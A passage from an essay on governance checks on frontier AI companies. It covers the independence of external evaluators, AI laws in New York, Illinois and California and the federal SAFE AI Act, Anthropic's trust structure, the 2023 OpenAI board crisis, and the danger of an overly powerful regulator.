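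The inspectors may also be too close to the companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its project looks more like consultancy than oversight.

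The companies also decide how long the inspectors stay, and no law yet requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep them. Gyges, writing before Anthropic announced its terms, objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. OpenAI's project with Apollo lasts four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one that lasts only six weeks. OpenAI can therefore respond to a critical report by not inviting the evaluator back, which gives an evaluator that wants more work a reason to soften its criticism.

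All four projects at OpenAI, as announced, concern how models behave or how well the company understands and monitors them. An executive who used a well-behaved model to gain power might therefore go unnoticed. To detect this, inspectors would need records of who in the company uses the models, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Forethought recommends sharing these records with trusted outsiders.

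### Laws for AI developers

A law can require a company to keep inspectors it would prefer to remove. Three American states have passed laws on advanced AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe these laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) covers the federal proposals, including the SAFE AI Act.

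| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
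| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside AI companies and liability for harm that models cause unintentionally |

The Illinois audit comes closest to making voluntary inspection permanent. Its effectiveness will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors, because a company that chooses and pays its own could look for a lenient one.

Incident reporting depends on the company noticing an incident and admitting to it. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but its law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. It will deter concealment only if the publicity hurts the company more than the fine does. California's whistleblower protections help expose concealed incidents, as long as the company still employs people who know what is going on.

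The SAFE AI Act would go much further. It would let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it had only one Republican backer.

All these laws regulate companies that develop AI, so they impose no duties on a person who only rents 10,000 agents from one of those companies. Legislators could ask the companies to identify their largest customers and report suspicious use, as banks do with large payments. But the companies, and any official with access to their reports, could then see in detail what customers were doing.

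### Boards and trusts

A company's own rules can restrain the people who run it without help from the state. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic described a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of shares. These shares let them choose a growing number of its directors, and eventually a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

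The trustees act mainly by choosing directors, who can replace the chief executive. This gives the trustees real power, but they depend on the company for most of what they know about it. If they became self-interested, they could keep choosing people like themselves.

Anthropic's IPO on 19 November 2026 raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, and valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day. At that value, a safety decision that lowered the share price by 1 per cent would cost shareholders $17.5 billion. Directors will therefore face more pressure when caution is expensive. Scattered public investors would find it hard to form a supermajority against the trustees, but a few founders and large funds might manage it.

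OpenAI's board found how hard it can be to remove a chief executive when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to bring him back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him then left the board. The company's dependence on its staff protected Altman. If AI did most of the work, the staff would have less power to save a chief executive or to resist a bad one.

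### Rotation and removal

None of these proposals limits how long one person may control a leading AI company or a huge AI workforce, so a founder with most of the votes can stay for life. *AgentCity* rotates its judges and Anthropic's trustees serve short terms, but these rules apply only to the people who do the checking.

Rotation is harder to apply to owners than to officeholders, because an owner forced to leave would expect compensation, while a departing president gives up only powers that belonged to the public. A government could issue fixed-term licences for the largest AI systems, or require companies to periodically replace the people who can approve dangerous uses. But the licences would change little if regulators were unlikely ever to refuse renewal, and a company could fill the approval positions with placeholders, as presidents have done with their own office.

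The public also cannot vote out or impeach the people who control AI companies. Customers can leave and shareholders can sometimes vote, but people harmed by an AI company may be neither. A court can imprison an owner for a crime or, rarely, break up a company for violating competition law, but it cannot remove someone simply for becoming too powerful to supervise. The Athenians could do this by voting to exile a leading citizen for ten years. They needed no proof of wrongdoing, so they could also exile someone merely for being unpopular.

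### When the checking body becomes the danger

A body powerful enough to restrain people augmented by AI might also be able to rule them. According to Transformer, the SAFE AI Act and the two other major proposals in Congress would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which had already made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. A president who could dismiss the head of the regulator might use the regulator's powers to punish a critic or protect a friendly company.

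The regulator would also need very capable AI to understand what the companies were doing, because it might miss a serious abuse if its systems were much weaker than theirs. But if it had the best systems and could also switch off everyone else's, its director would have the kind of advantage the regulator was supposed to prevent.

One answer is to divide the powers to inspect, stop and run AI systems among separate bodies. Inspectors could publish their findings but not give orders, and a separate agency could stop a dangerous system but not run it. Rome's tribunes similarly could block the Senate but commanded no army. An official can still abuse the power to stop systems by blocking one company's and sparing its rival's. That danger would be smaller if the agency had to publish its reasons and the block ended after a few weeks unless a court extended it.

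The states offer another safeguard, because none of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws. A federal regulator that protected a favoured company could not excuse it from an audit in Illinois or an incident report in New York. The company would then have to win over several governments with different voters and parties in charge, which is harder than winning over one. Honest companies would also have to deal with all of these governments.
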